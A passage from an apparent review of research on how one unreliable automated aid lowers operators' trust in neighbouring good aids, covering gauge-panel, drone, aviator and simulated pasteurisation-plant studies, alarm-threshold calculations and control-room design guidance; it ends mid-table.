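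Jackson and colleagues tested part of this explanation by making false alarms and misses equally noticeable, and found that trust fell by similar amounts with either kind of error. Their participants had only one aid, so the result is only indirect evidence about spillover. It suggests, though, that the greater harm from false alarms on the gauge panel may depend on how noticeable the misses were. If operators learn about misses from incident reports or from feedback after each decision, the effects of those misses could spread just as widely.

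### Setting the threshold of one alarm among several

A designer normally sets an alarm's threshold by weighing its own false alarms against its own misses. If errors also reduce reliance on neighbouring aids, that loss belongs in the calculation. The evidence needed to set off an alarm can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sensor readings are when there is an event than when there is none. Let *p* be the share of occasions with an event, *C* the direct cost of a false alarm and *M* the direct cost of a miss. Let *s* and *t* be the further costs that a false alarm and a miss cause through lost reliance on other aids. To keep the total cost as low as possible, the alarm should sound when the likelihood ratio exceeds

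((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((*C* + *s*) / (*M* + *t*))

In an invented case, events occur on 1% of occasions and a miss does as much direct harm as 500 false alarms. Without spillover, the threshold is 99 × 1/500, or about 0.2. The alarm should sound even when the readings are almost five times as probable without an event as with one, and most of its alarms will be false. Suppose each false alarm does as much harm through the other aids as it does directly, so *s* is 1. If a miss does half as much harm through the other aids as a false alarm does, *t* is 0.5 and the threshold doubles to about 0.4. The alarm is still sensitive, but it should no longer sound on some of the weakest evidence.

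The threshold rises by almost the same amount if misses spread just as much as false alarms. With *t* equal to 1, the result is still about 0.4, because one more unit hardly changes a cost of 500. The case for raising the threshold therefore requires only that false alarms spread at all and that the direct cost of a miss is much higher, which is usually why the designer chose a low threshold.

The right threshold also depends on the other aids on the panel. If an alarm works alone, *s* is zero because there are no other aids to affect, but the same alarm among seven good aids could reduce operators' reliance on all of them. A designer who adjusts each alarm separately will overlook this effect and set every threshold somewhat too low. However, raising a threshold causes more misses on that gauge. If those misses are intolerable, the designer needs a detector that better separates events from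 non-events, since moving the existing detector's threshold only trades one kind of error for the other.

### Complete merging or partial spillover

Keller and Rice's conclusion describes complete merging. In partial spillover, the operator still trusts the good aid more than the poor one. Both can be written as

trust in an aid = (1 − *w*) × own record + *w* × average record of all the aids

where *w* is the weight that the operator gives to the system as a whole. Component-specific trust corresponds to *w* = 0 and complete merging to *w* = 1. The table shows what each would do to trust or reliance.

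| Comparison | Component-specific trust | Partial spillover | Complete merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good aid in a mixed panel, against the same aid in an all-good panel | No change | Lower | Lower |
| Good aid against poor aid, within a mixed panel | Full gap | Smaller gap | No gap |
| Poor aid in a mixed panel, against the same aid in an all-poor panel | No change | Higher | Higher |

Only comparing the aids within the mixed panel can distinguish partial spillover from complete merging. A lower score for the good aids, the result researchers usually emphasise, is consistent with any *w* above zero. The eight-gauge design can't show whether neighbouring good aids raise reliance on a poor one, because seven of its aids were always perfect and it therefore had no all-poor panel for comparison.

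Lopez and colleagues read the gauge experiments as showing partial spillover, in which participants lost trust in the unreliable aid and "a lesser amount" in the reliable ones. They attribute this to participants not completely discriminating between the aids. The word "largely" in Geels and colleagues' conclusion also suggests that some discrimination remained. It is harder to show that participants did not discriminate at all, because that requires evidence that no gap exists, and 36 participants are too few to rule out a modest one. Even if every participant in the two-gauge experiment contributed a score for both aids, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about half a standard deviation, and would often have missed a smaller one.

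Partial spillover therefore explains the series better, although merging may be nearly complete when people have little information about which aid is at fault, as with Shaw's uninformed participants. Ross's trust ratings, from a task where people could watch the video for themselves, fall about midway between no spillover and complete merging. The narrower gap between the two aids in mixed pairs gives a *w* of about 0.45.

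Two different problems can produce the same *w*. One operator may know which aid is faulty and still feel uneasy about the rest. Another may have noticed several errors but forgotten which aids made them, and so can only judge all the aids by their average reliability. Researchers could distinguish these problems by asking participants to estimate each aid's reliability or to name the worst one. The forgetful operator needs a display that records each aid's errors, while the uneasy one already knows which aid is faulty and may need practice in acting on that knowledge.

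Even partial spillover can hurt performance. Lopez and colleagues describe a flight-simulation study by Bean, Rice and Keller (2011), in which system-wide trust worsened performance with every subsystem, including the reliable ones. They also associate system-wide trust with slower responses and more unnecessary checking of aids.

### More good aids for each poor one

Complete merging, in Keller and Rice's sense, predicts that one poor aid matters less on a large panel, because each additional perfect aid raises the average reliability. The table gives the predicted changes, in percentage points, for the reliabilities in the three sets of experiments. It assumes that an operator treats every aid as having the panel's average reliability, and that each two-gauge pair contains one perfect aid.

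| Panel | Poor aid's reliability | Average reliability | Predicted fall for each good aid | Predicted rise for the poor aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two gauges | 85% | 92.5% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Two gauges | 75% | 87.5% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Four gauges | 70% | 92.5% | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Eight gauges | 70% | 96.25% | 3.75 | 26.25 |

On the eight-gauge panel, each of the seven good aids loses less than four points, but their losses total 26.25 points, more than on any smaller panel. An operator who averages across the aids would also treat a 70% reliable aid as if it were 96% reliable. So as the panel grows, the total spillover may not shrink even if the spillover onto each good aid does, and the danger shifts towards trusting the poor aid too much.

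Rice and colleagues sometimes describe system-wide trust in another way, as treating all the aids as unreliable once one of them is. In that case, operators would trust every perfect aid only as much as the 70% aid, whether there were three perfect aids or seven, and they would not over-trust the 70% aid.

Spillover occurred in the experiments with one, three and seven good aids for each poor one, so a large majority of perfect aids does not eliminate it. The experiments do not show whether spillover shrinks as the proportion of good aids rises. Between the two-gauge and four-gauge experiments, the researchers changed the ratio, the type of error and the workload, any of which could have made the effect larger or smaller. The eight-gauge experiment had more participants, so it could have detected a weaker effect than the earlier experiments could.

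Simple averaging may understate the effect on large panels. If each good aid can lose only 3.75 points, any difference between spillover from false alarms and spillover from misses must fall within that range and would be hard to detect, yet Tunstall and colleagues detected one. Participants may have given each error they noticed more weight than its share of the panel's outputs justified. A proper test would keep the task and the poor aid's errors the same and vary only the number of good aids.

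### Limits and the contrast with Ross

The series provides less independent evidence than six separate studies would, because the conference papers and journal articles overlap in design and authorship. The six publications may report only three or four experiments, all from one research group. The participants came from university samples, and Rice and colleagues leave open whether trained pilots would respond the same way. Pilots have more experience with each device and usually know something about which ones share parts.

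Failures were also far more common than in real equipment. An aid that makes only misses can be wrong only when a failure occurs, so if reliability means the share of all outputs that are correct, a 70% reliable aid of this kind requires a failure on at least 30% of trials. An operator of a real panel with rare failures might work for months without seeing the aid make an error.

The gauges were alike, and the aids did similar jobs. People may find it more natural to treat eight copies of the same device as one system than to merge a fuel gauge's alarm with a radar display. Looks alone may matter little. Lopez and colleagues report that Kluck and colleagues (2018) still found system-wide trust when they gave four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes, though those drones also all did the same job. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an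 Aviation Environment*, found spillover in a task with two drones, so it isn't unique to gauges.

Rice and colleagues call the effect strong, whereas agreement with Ross's good aid dropped by only 0.28 of a standard deviation. Sample size explains some of the contrast. An 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Ross's would require about 200 people in each of two groups. If Keller and Rice had compared two groups of 18, the observed difference would have had to be at least 0.68 of a standard deviation to reach the usual level of significance. When researchers report spillover from a small experiment, the effect they observed is therefore nearly always large, and some of its size is probably due to chance.

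The comparison conditions also differed. The eight-gauge experiment compared people who had a poor aid with people whose aids never erred. People who see no errors can learn to follow every output without checking, and the first few errors may end that habit on every gauge. Even Ross's participants with two 95% reliable aids saw some errors, so they never had a set of perfect aids to lose trust in. Real aids are rarely perfect, so Ross's comparison is closer to the choice most designers face.

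The tasks may also have contributed to the difference. Ross's participants could judge most rooms correctly without an aid, so they may have used their own judgement throughout and had less reliance on the aids to lose. Ross also counted agreement with all recommendations together. Because most rooms were empty and easy to agree about, the combined figure could understate any loss of compliance when the good aid reported a bomb or a terrorist. Separate figures for alarms and silences in Ross's data would show whether that happened. A gauge experiment that compared four 95% aids with three 95% aids and one 75% aid would show how much of the stronger effect depends on starting with perfect aids.

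## Drones, target recognition and military aviators

One person can supervise several drones at once, each with software that recognises targets or avoids collisions, and some drones will work better than others. The results of experiments with simulated drones mostly match those of the gauge experiments: one poor machine can lower trust in good ones. The little evidence from military aviators is less worrying, although neither of the two main studies could have detected a small effect.

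### A perfect drone beside a weak one

In a 2026 thesis at Old Dominion University, Jackson had participants watch two drones fly to their goals while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. One drone appears to have been perfectly reliable throughout, while the other was 60% or 90% reliable, with errors biased towards either false alarms or misses. Participants trusted and used the perfect drone less when the other drone performed poorly.

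On this reading of the design, participants saw some errors even in the better condition, because the second drone was wrong 10% of the time. The difference between conditions therefore can't come only from the loss of a flawless record, as it could in the eight-gauge results. This suggests that reliance on a good drone can fall further as the other drone gets worse.

Jackson describes the evidence as "data patterns" in trust, behaviour and performance, and concludes that unreliable automation "may hinder" all three. This wording does not establish that every difference was statistically significant. The thesis therefore supports the direction of the effect, but it gives designers no estimate of how much an unreliable drone would reduce reliance. A drone that is wrong four times in ten is also an extreme case.

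Jackson presents multitasking and the type of error as gaps in earlier research, but Keller and Rice had already combined gauge monitoring with a tracking task, and the eight-gauge experiments had compared false alarms with misses. The thesis adds a more realistic task with moving vehicles and another piece of automation to manage. If the collision-avoidance aid served both, participants also had some reason to see the two drones as parts of one system.

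### The cost of checking the good drones

The four-drone experiment by Walliser and colleagues shows how spillover might impair an operator's performance. Participants could check a photograph before accepting a drone's label. Among those who had information about the drones' performance, people with one inaccurate drone identified fewer targets correctly, checked more often and spent longer looking at the photographs.

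Some of this is sensible. If one drone in four mislabels 30% of its targets, an operator who accepts every label will be right 92.5% of the time instead of 100%, so that drone's photographs are worth checking. The spillover is clearer in the lower trust ratings for the three perfect drones and in Shaw's finding that people without this information checked all four drones about equally often.

Checking an accurate drone's labels can reduce accuracy as well as waste time. In an invented example, an operator receives 40 labels, ten from each of four drones. Three of the drones are right 95% of the time, and the fourth is right 70% of the time. The operator reads photographs correctly 90% of the time, always goes with their own reading after looking at one, and spends 2.5 seconds on each, the maximum in Shaw's experiment.

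| What the operator checks | Viewing time | Expected errors in 40 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 seconds | 4.5 |
| Only the 70% drone | 25 seconds | 2.5 |
| All four drones | 100 seconds | 4.0 |

Checking every drone's labels takes four times as long as checking only the weak drone's, and achieves only a quarter of the gain in accuracy, because the operator overrules the reliable drones' correct labels more often than they fix the wrong ones. An operator who overruled a reliable drone only when the photograph was unmistakable would make fewer errors, but would still spend the extra time.

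Walliser and colleagues recommend carefully designed cues and training to reduce spillover. In this example, the most useful cue would mark the labels worth checking. A general warning that the system sometimes makes mistakes could prompt the operator to check all four drones.

### Misses and trust ratings

The collision-avoidance experiment that Jackson and colleagues published in February 2026 used only one aid at a time, so it could not test spillover, but it does affect how researchers should look for it. Yusuke Yamani, who supervised Jackson's thesis and worked on the experiment, gave more detail in his talk *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025). He reported that the researchers compared a perfect aid with several 70% reliable ones, including one prone to false alarms and one prone to misses. Trust grew during the session only with the perfect aid.

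The researchers also tested whether trust explained the effect of errors on behaviour. It explained the effect on compliance, as errors lowered trust and people with less trust complied less with alarms. Participants' reliance on the aid's silence also changed, but their trust ratings did not account for the change.

An earlier dissertation from the same university, Chancey's (2016) *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, found a similar separation. In it, 88 people flew a simulator while responding to an alarm system that was 60% or 90% reliable. Reliability affected compliance with alarms only when the system was prone to false alarms, and reliance on silence only when it was prone to misses. Trust helped explain the effects of false alarms, but only among participants in a high-risk condition. It never explained the effect of misses on reliance.

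If the same is true of several aids, an operator who has seen one drone miss a hazard might start checking the other drones without rating them as less trustworthy. This spillover would appear in a record of the operator's checks but not in a questionnaire. Chancey's results also suggest that experiments with little at stake for participants may poorly reflect how trust affects behaviour on a real mission.

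### Army aviators and the automation they chose to use

Most of these participants were students, but in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In each five-minute trial, the aviators simultaneously tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and answered communications. They could automate any of these four subtasks whenever they liked, or wait for a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped.

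The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. Ranes and colleagues report no trial that mixed the two levels across subtasks, so the study did not test whether a poor aid on one subtask reduces reliance on a good aid for another.

The aviators used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%, and their trust ratings did not predict how much they used it. Their use varied more by subtask. Out of 68 opportunities for each subtask (one per aviator per trial), they chose to automate resource management 59 times, tracking 51 times, communications 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

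Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels of reliability "good enough" when they had so much to do. Five minutes may also have been too short for them to notice the difference, especially as the researchers lowered reliability partly by making the automation respond more slowly. With 17 people, a modest difference in use could easily have gone undetected.

If operators don't visibly use a 70% reliable aid less than a 90% reliable one, a study has little chance of finding spillover, because any effect on the aid next to it will probably be smaller still. Ranes and colleagues also measured reliance by how long the automation was switched on, which would miss spillover that made aviators watch an aid more closely without switching it off. They suspect that aviators did leave the automation on while watching it closely, because using more of it improved performance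 without making the work feel easier.

The researchers could test spillover in the same simulator with a small change. In some trials, they could make the tracking automation 70% reliable and the automation for the other three subtasks 90% reliable, then compare results on those three subtasks with results from trials in which all four were 90% reliable. They would also need a separate trust rating for each subtask, because they can't tell from one rating per trial which automation the aviator distrusts.

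### Fighter pilots and a drone that fell behind

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and several colleagues tested spillover on professionals, and their results count against it. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, reports that 13 current and retired fighter pilots flew six missions with four drones each in a realistic cockpit simulator. In four of the missions, one drone made an error. The researchers detected no drop in the pilots' trust in the other drones, although the faulty drone increased the pilots' workload.

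The pilots' experience may explain the result, but the experiment also made it unusually easy to know which drone was at fault. In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper describe the error as a drone lagging behind the formation before correcting itself. If a pilot did not report the error within 20 seconds, an air battle manager told the pilot about it over the headset. Shaw's uninformed students, by contrast, might never have learned which drone had mislabelled a target. The experiment did not test students in the cockpit simulator, so it cannot show whether they would have done as well as the pilots under the same conditions.

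The study also had only 13 pilots. If each pilot contributed one average difference in trust, a sample that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a spillover of about 0.85 of a standard deviation. It would usually miss a drop of 0.28 of a standard deviation, like the one Ross found with ground robots. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to repeat the study with different people and in different settings.

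At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one of four drones to strike a ground target. This choice is a good test of whether pilots can tell a faulty drone from the others, but it doesn't measure spillover well, because a pilot who had lost some confidence in all four would still have to choose one. Letting pilots call off the strike, or carry it out themselves, would reveal a general loss of confidence.

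Lyons and colleagues also tried to reduce spillover by dividing some of the fleets into two types of drone, called SNAKE and LION, with supposedly different capabilities. This made no detectable difference, but the pilots had shown no clear spillover, so there was little to reduce. Lyons also thought the missions might not have given pilots enough reason to care which type they were using.

### Disclosing an aid's false alarms

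If operators confuse good and bad aids because they don't know how reliable each one is, an obvious remedy is to tell them. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* tested a version of this with 70 people who searched sonar images for underwater mines. Half of the images contained a mine. The single aid was 83% reliable at both of its settings, which differed in the balance between false alarms and misses. The percentages in the table are calculated from the study's counts.

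| Setting | Mines found, of 50 | False alarms, of 50 empty images | Alarms that were correct | Silences that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 39 | 6 | 87% | 80% |
| More false alarms | 45 | 12 | 79% | 88% |

Participants who did not know about the settings reported mines more readily when the aid reported them more readily. Informed participants kept their standard of evidence roughly constant. Knowing the settings therefore made participants less likely to copy the aid's bias, but it did not significantly improve their ability to find mines.

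The informed group trusted the aid more, but it was not clear that this helped. After some practice, participants were right on 84% of images without the aid, compared with 81% and 82% with it. If their errors had been independent of the aid's, combining the two judgements ideally would have given about 92% accuracy. Participants gained none of this benefit, whether or not they knew the false-alarm rate.

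One problem may have been how the instructions stated the false alarm rate. They gave it as 12% or 24% of "the trials", but these were percentages of the images without a mine. False alarms occurred on 6% or 12% of all images, so a participant who took the instructions literally would have expected twice as many as the aid produced.

An operator needs to know more than the correct false-alarm rate to judge whether to believe a particular alarm, because the answer also depends on how common mines are. At the setting with more false alarms, 79% of alarms in the experiment were correct, but only about 4% would be if 1% of images contained a mine. The researchers suggest testing whether operators do better when they know this percentage, called the positive predictive value.

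This figure would be even more useful with several aids. Two drones might have identical recognition software, but if one searches a busy road and the other an empty desert, their alarms may not be equally likely to be correct. An operator who knew only that both had the same false-alarm rate would have no reason to treat them differently. Because the mine experiment used one aid, it can't show whether better figures would reduce spillover more than disclosure and feedback did in the four-drone experiment.

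### Which vehicles and sensors belong together

Setting a minimum reliability for each drone or sensor does not address spillover, because spillover depends on which ones are combined. The planner of a mixed fleet also needs to decide which machines one operator will see together and what the display will show about each.

The most defensible way to group machines is by shared causes of failure. Different aircraft that run the same recognition software may make the same mistakes. A camera and a radar on one aircraft may fail for unrelated reasons and need separate records. A display organised only by aircraft would hide both facts. None of the drone experiments compared ways of grouping machines on a display, so planners should test a layout before they depend on it.

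Giving the drones different names or shapes is unlikely to be enough, judging by the experiments that tried it. A record of each drone's errors offers more information, such as "three wrong in the last ten labels" beside one drone and "one wrong in the last sixty" beside another. But the system can keep such a record only if someone finds out what each target was, which may take days or never happen.

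Robotic swarms need a different approach. Their members coordinate by responding to their nearest neighbours, so the operator usually deals with the whole group and can reasonably have one level of trust in it. In an online experiment, people became less willing to rely on a swarm as its members degraded, even after the researchers accounted for how well the swarm found targets (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024, *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*). People may therefore stop relying on a damaged swarm that is still finding targets well. The researchers recommend showing operators both the swarm's performance and its health.

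If a weak drone has to stay in a conventional fleet, the planner can restrict how the operator uses it. In the 40-target example, the best policy was to check every label from the 70% drone and accept the labels from the other drones. The software could enforce this by requiring the operator to open the photograph before accepting a label from the 70% drone.

Prompts to hand a task to automation also need care, because operators may accept help from a less reliable aid when they are busiest and have the least time to catch its mistakes. The Army aviators accepted more prompts when they were busy, and used automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable.

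### Testing a mixed fleet before fielding

Testing only the planned fleet can show that operators distinguish between its drones, but it cannot rule out that the weak drone has harmed performance with the others. The comparisons for a fleet of three good drones and one weak one might be as follows.

| Fleet | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Three good drones and one weak drone | How do operators treat each drone in the planned fleet? |
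| Four good drones | Does the weak drone reduce reliance on the good ones? |
| Three good drones only | Is the weak drone worth including? |
| Four weak drones | Do good neighbours make operators trust the weak drone too much? |

Ross's experiment did not include a fleet of three drones for comparison. Testers should score this fleet on the whole mission, including any targets it fails to reach, because a weak drone might still be useful even if it slightly reduces reliance on the others.

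The trial should record each decision to accept, reject or check a drone's output, and report results separately for alarms and silences. After each mission, testers can ask operators which drone made an error, as Mator and Piper describe, and have them rate each drone separately. The answers would help distinguish operators who have lost track of which drone erred from those who are uneasy about the whole fleet.

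Few military units can spare enough operators to detect a small effect. If every operator uses both fleets, a trial needs about 34 people for an 80% chance of detecting a change of half a standard deviation, and about 100 for one as small as Ross's. A smaller trial can still be useful if the testers decide beforehand how much spillover they can tolerate. Suppose they measure how much more often 17 operators check the good drones in the mixed fleet, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval will extend about 5 points either side of the average change. If that average is zero, the testers can rule out an increase of 10 points but not one of 3.

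Testers also have to decide how often the drones should fail. Yamani describes error rates of around 30% in earlier experiments as unrealistically high. But if a drone makes one error in every 100 outputs, an operator needs to check about 300 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing an error. A practical trial could use long missions with realistic error rates to test whether operators learn the difference between the drones in ordinary use, and shorter missions with planted errors to test what operators do after a failure.

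The order of the missions also matters. An operator who has just worked with a weak drone may remain suspicious during the next mission, even if every drone in it is good. That would lower trust in the all-good fleet used for comparison and make spillover look smaller than it is. This effect could have hidden some spillover in Lyons's results, because all the pilots flew missions both with and without a faulty drone. To avoid the problem, testers can start half of the operators with the all-good fleet and half with the mixed one, and compare the two groups on their first missions before analysing the rest.

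## Simulated plants and control rooms in process control

Operators in a dairy, refinery or power station may supervise many automatic controllers and alarms from one control room. The sensors behind them vary in quality. A switch on a motor can show almost perfectly whether the motor is running, but a leak detector detects leaks indirectly, from noisy pressure or flow readings. The units are also connected, unlike the gauges in Rice's experiments. If a pump slows down, liquid spends longer in the next heater and gets hotter, so a temperature alarm may sound even though the heater is working properly.

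An operator who hears that alarm has to decide whether it is false, the heater has failed or the problem started upstream. As the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out, something is probably wrong with the process when an operator needs to take over manually. The operator then has to take unusual actions, and needs more skill and a lighter workload than normal.

Much of a plant's automation acts on its own, so it is not strictly an aid. Operators rely on an automatic controller by leaving it on, and can take manual control if they distrust it. Researchers in the 1990s used simulated plants to study this choice, and their results are the main evidence that operators can distrust one machine without coming to distrust others.

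### A milk plant with a faulty pump

In the best-known experiments, participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant (Muir and Moray, 1996, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*). Jieun Lee rebuilt the task and described it in detail in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020).

In a simulated pasteurisation plant, raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a three-way valve. If the milk is between 70 and 85°C, the valve lets it through as finished product. Cooler milk returns to the main vat, and hotter milk is burnt and wasted. The operator tries to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible without emptying the vat. In Jieun Lee's version, operators always set the heating by hand but could set the pump rate themselves or switch the pump to automatic.

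The researchers gave the pump two kinds of fault. A control fault made it deliver a different flow from the one requested, and a display fault made the screen show a different flow from the real one. Each could be absent, constant or random, which gave nine versions of the plant. In Jieun Lee's replication, a constant fault added 10% and a random fault varied around the correct value with a standard deviation of 2%. Participants completed four runs on each version. After every run, they separately rated their trust in the pump's response, its display and the pump overall.

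Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced participants' trust in it, even when the plant's output was not affected. Participants used automation they trusted and switched to manual control when they distrusted it. They also monitored automation less when they trusted it more.

### Where the distrust spread

Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of a component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but they found no spread to an independent component or to other systems. The two functions were presumably the pump's control and display. The independent component was probably the three-way valve, since Jieun Lee reports that they found no significant effect there.

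It is reasonable for doubt about one of the pump's functions to spread to the other, because the display alone can't show which has failed. Suppose the operator asks for 20 litres a second and the screen shows 22. Either the pump is delivering 10% too much, or it is delivering 20 and the display reads 10% too high. To find out which, the operator has to check something else, such as how fast the main vat is emptying.

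The valve is also physically connected to the pump. If the pump delivers too much milk, the milk may leave the heater too cool, and the valve will send it back. The operator then sees the valve diverting milk more often because of a fault in the pump. If participants kept trusting the valve, as the results suggest, their distrust was limited to the faulty component and did not simply follow the flow of milk through the plant. The valve also followed a simple rule that operators could check against the temperature, which may have helped them keep trusting it.

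Muir and Moray found no spread to an independent component, but they had few participants, so this is weaker evidence than the spread they did find. Jieun Lee describes a group of 12 as larger than theirs, which suggests they had at most 11. A study with 11 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 0.94 of a standard deviation, far larger than the drop in reliance that Ross found.

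Jieun Lee didn't ask participants about the valve, so the replication does not settle the question. It does allow another look at spread within the pump. The table shows mean trust out of 100, averaged across the nine versions of the plant.

| Condition | Trust in the pump's response | Trust in its display |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate display | 84.2 | 81.8 |
| Display 10% too high | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| Display randomly wrong | 77.1 | 77.8 |
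| Accurate control | 80.1 | 80.6 |
| Control 10% too high | 78.0 | 78.5 |
| Control randomly wrong | 81.6 | 80.1 |

Display faults lowered trust in the pump's response by six or seven points, more than they lowered trust in the display. Participants may have mistaken bad readings for pump faults. But none of the differences in the table is statistically significant, and the analysis covered only nine people after Jieun Lee excluded three whose plants had shut down. Random display faults did significantly reduce trust in the pump overall, from 83 to 75. In interviews afterwards, participants who had noticed errors could not explain how the control and display faults differed.

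The replication also found a much weaker link between trust and use of the automatic pump, with a correlation of 0.31. Participants left the pump in automatic mode 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original experiment. Three of the nine participants used only automatic control, and three used only manual control. Jieun Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the original experiment, and that some participants may have lacked confidence in their manual control.

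### Two pumps, one with a fault

In a companion study from 1992, John D. Lee and Neville Moray used a pasteurisation plant with more than one automatic controller. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the plant as having two pumps and a heater, each of which participants could run manually or automatically. Over three days, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Trust grew slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply after pump faults on trials 26 and 40.

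Lee and See cite this study and Muir and Moray's as evidence that a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in "similar, but functionally independent" controllers. The similarity matters for the comparison with gauges, because if people still trusted one pump after a similar one failed, they must have been using more than obvious differences to tell them apart.

Lee and Moray also modelled how trust recovers. In their model, trust on each trial depends on trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault has occurred. The effect of a single fault therefore fades gradually. If a fault lowers trust by *d* points and a share *φ* of the loss carries over to each new trial, the loss remaining after *k* trials without a fault is *dφᵏ*. For example, if *d* is 3 points and *φ* is 0.8 (both invented values), about 1.5 points of the loss remain after three trials and 0.3 after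 ten.

In practice, trust can recover more slowly or incompletely. Lee and See suggest that one reason trust did not fully recover is that an operator who has switched a pump to manual can't see whether its automatic controller is working again. Manual control may also help to keep distrust specific to the faulty pump. Running that pump by hand reminds the operator which device caused the trouble, while the other controllers continue to work in automatic mode and build up their own records. People who only watch a panel of gauges don't have this reminder.

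The choice between manual and automatic control also depends on the operator's confidence in their own skill. In the thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John D. Lee (1992) modelled operators' use of three automatic controllers, based on their trust, self-confidence and general leaning towards manual or automatic control. The model explained 61% to 87% of the variation in use. In another experiment in the thesis, operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it.

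A fault in one controller could change how much an operator relies on another, even if the operator's trust in the second controller stays the same. An operator who takes over a pump from its faulty controller has less time to run the heater by hand, and may leave the heater in automatic mode more than before. This would hide any loss of confidence in the heater's controller, unless the researchers also recorded how often the operator checked it.

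In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, 75 people used an automated aid to help them identify pictures they had seen before. When the aid was wrong, their trust in it fell more if their own final answer was also wrong. If plant operators react in the same way, a pump fault that spoils a batch will reduce trust more than an identical fault that someone catches in time. The loss of trust would then depend partly on the heater, the valve and the operator, although none of them affects the pump's reliability.

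### How the plants compare with the gauges

The plant experiments support component-specific trust, while the gauge experiments mostly suggest system-wide trust. Both results could be right, because the tasks differ in ways that affect how easily people can track each component separately.

Plant operators have more time than the gauge participants did to learn what each machine does. Participants in Jieun Lee's replication needed 8 to 17 training sessions before the main experiment. They also gave each subsystem its own instructions and could see the effects in the vat and the finished milk. The gauge participants watched near-identical devices, and in the first experiment they also had to track a moving target.

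However, the evidence for spillover onto good gauges comes from people's behaviour, while the claim that distrust stayed within one plant component is based mainly on trust ratings from a few people. Chancey's alarm experiment showed that errors can change behaviour without a matching change in trust. So Muir and Moray's participants could have kept rating the valve highly while checking it a little more often.

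The plant results are therefore good evidence that people can distrust one component without rejecting the whole system, but they don't show that trained operators are immune to spillover. They also suggest that distrust is most likely to spill over between two functions when both belong to the same machine and the display does not show which one has failed, a practical risk that the gauge studies could not reveal.

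### Guidance for control rooms

Guidance for nuclear plants directly addresses this problem of locating a fault. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) sets out principles that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can use to review control-room designs. Brookhaven National Laboratory and the NRC produced the work.

One example from O'Hara and colleagues is an automatic system that keeps the level in a tank constant. If the tank starts to leak, the system pumps in more water and the level stays normal, so the operator may not notice the leak. When the pump can no longer keep up, the operator has to work out quickly whether the automation or the tank has failed. O'Hara and colleagues therefore want the display to show the automation together with the equipment it controls. In the milk plant, this would mean showing the requested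 flow, the measured flow and the change in vat level side by side.

O'Hara and colleagues also want operators to know when they can rely on the automation, when to supervise it more closely and when not to use it at all. The display should give the automation's reliability for each function and context. For an alarm's reliability, O'Hara and colleagues separate misses from false alarms. If automation becomes unreliable as conditions change, it should warn operators early enough for them to take a more active role.

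Following this advice would show operators that two aids differ in reliability, but O'Hara and colleagues give no rule for combining the aids and do not discuss whether a poor aid reduces reliance on a good one. They acknowledge that reliability is hard to measure and display for complex functions such as diagnosis, and caution that many of the studies they reviewed used students, simple tasks and desktop displays.

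The NRC's main handbook for reviewers is the *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*. O'Hara and Fleger (2020) wrote the third revision. According to a separate NRC report, that revision included guidance on detecting and managing degraded digital instrumentation. The fourth revision covers alarms, automation and degraded instrumentation in separate sections, and adds a section on integrating the interface's resources. A leak detector that has become less accurate since installation could fall under all four sections, so a reviewer needs to consider them together.

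Outside the nuclear industry, designers commonly use three documents on alarm management: the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682 and the British guide EEMUA 191. Their central principle is that an alarm should alert the operator to an abnormal condition that needs a timely response. Engineers review each proposed alarm and record its cause, its priority, the consequence of ignoring it and the correct response. Once the plant is running, they track how many alarms operators receive and fix those that sound needlessly.

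This process improves individual alarms and limits the operator's total load, but it is not designed to compare the reliability of neighbouring alarms. A common benchmark is an average of at most about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator, or roughly 144 a day. A leak detector that sounded once every two days would hardly affect that average, even if 19 of every 20 alarms were false. Engineers who want to protect a reliable alarm from the effects of an unreliable one nearby need to track how often each alarm is correct when it sounds.

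### A pump alarm and a leak detector on one panel

Suppose a panel has two alarms, with invented but plausible figures for each. The first sounds when a pump trips, meaning it shuts down unexpectedly. The pump trips 20 times a year, and the alarm detects every trip and gives one false alarm. The second alarm detects leaks in the pipe that feeds the pump. It detects nine of the ten leaks that occur each year, but also gives 171 false alarms. About 95% of the pump-trip alarms are correct, compared with 5% of the leak alarms.

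After each leak alarm, someone inspects the pipe for 20 minutes. If the alarm is correct, the inspector finds the leak half an hour after it started. Staff find any other leak on their regular rounds, after six hours on average. The table compares the main options over a year.

| Option | Leaks the detector catches | False leak alarms that sound in the control room | Hours of leakage | Hours spent on false alarms |
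|---|---|---|---|---|
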